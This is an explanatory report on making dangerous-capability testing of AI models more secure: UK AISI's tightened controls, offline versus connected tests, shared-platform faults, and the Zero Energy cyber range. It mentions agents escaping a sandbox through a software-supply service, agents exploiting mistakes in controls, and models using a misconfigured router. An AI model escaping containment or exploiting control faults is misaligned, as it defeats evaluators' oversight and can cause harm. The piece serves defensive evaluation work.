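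*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 1 October 2026) describes three changes that UK AISI made before it resumed testing. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It called this the first phase of the work. Several of its teams took part, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, so staff who might have been testing models were improving security instead.

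Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 all came out during UK AISI's pause. Some testing continued, but even full access to those models would have been less useful while the highest-risk cyber tests were unavailable.

Evaluators can do some of the security work before a new model arrives. In October, three US agencies published practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies recommend a short list of permitted network connections, computers that are used only once, ways to stop an agent quickly, and drills. They also advise designers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

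An evaluator could also test a new model's ability to escape before giving it more freedom. UK AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for this purpose, in March 2026. But a model that scores low on it could still cause harm through an internet connection left open by mistake.

### Should dangerous tests be offline?

In an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists asked organisations to disconnect models with cyberattack abilities from the internet by default, at least at first. They also asked for an international body to set containment standards, and for a system to record and publish failures.

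Running the tests offline would have prevented most of the harm in these incidents, but it would make some tests less realistic, because a real attacker can search for information and download tools. An evaluator can copy common tools into the sandbox beforehand, but can't predict everything a capable agent might look for. An offline test could therefore underestimate what the model would do for an attacker.

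The best compromise may be to run every model offline first, then allow limited connections only in tests that need them, with someone able to stop the run. This takes more time, but the evaluator would still have the offline results if it later had to pause the connected tests. Even a narrow connection needs careful checking, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant only to supply software.

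### When evaluators share the same fault

Sharing test environments saves evaluators months of work, but a mistake in a shared environment affects everyone who uses it. Suppose ten evaluators each have their own platform, and each platform has a 10 per cent chance of a fault serious enough to stop testing in a given quarter. On average, one evaluator will have to stop that quarter, and if the faults are independent, the chance that all ten stop at once is negligible. If all ten use one platform with the same risk, the average is still one, but the chance that they all stop at once rises to 10 per cent.

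A shared platform may still be safer overall, because more people look for faults in it and each fix benefits everyone. The main danger is having no alternative, so evaluators could keep a simpler second environment ready for their most important tests, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same network settings or software.

They also need to know which results a fault has affected. SC Media's commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network rules, the target and the model's safeguards. It also suggests contracts that require an evaluator to tell all affected customers about a serious fault, even if someone else's test revealed it.

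Good records could save a lot of time. Reading all 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed, at five minutes each, would take one person 11,750 hours, or about six years of full-time work. If records showed that only 1,000 runs had used a faulty environment, reading those would take just over two weeks.

In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

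But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer computers. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well when one virtual computer ran inside another. If all three models had the same advantages, the comparison between them is still useful. It is less clear how the two successful models would have done on the network UK AISI meant to build.

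An evaluator can correct this kind of fault and run the test again if it still has access to the model. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so ten new runs in parallel might take two or three days and cost a little over $4,000. If access has ended, the evaluator has to ask the developer for more time or publish the result with a warning.
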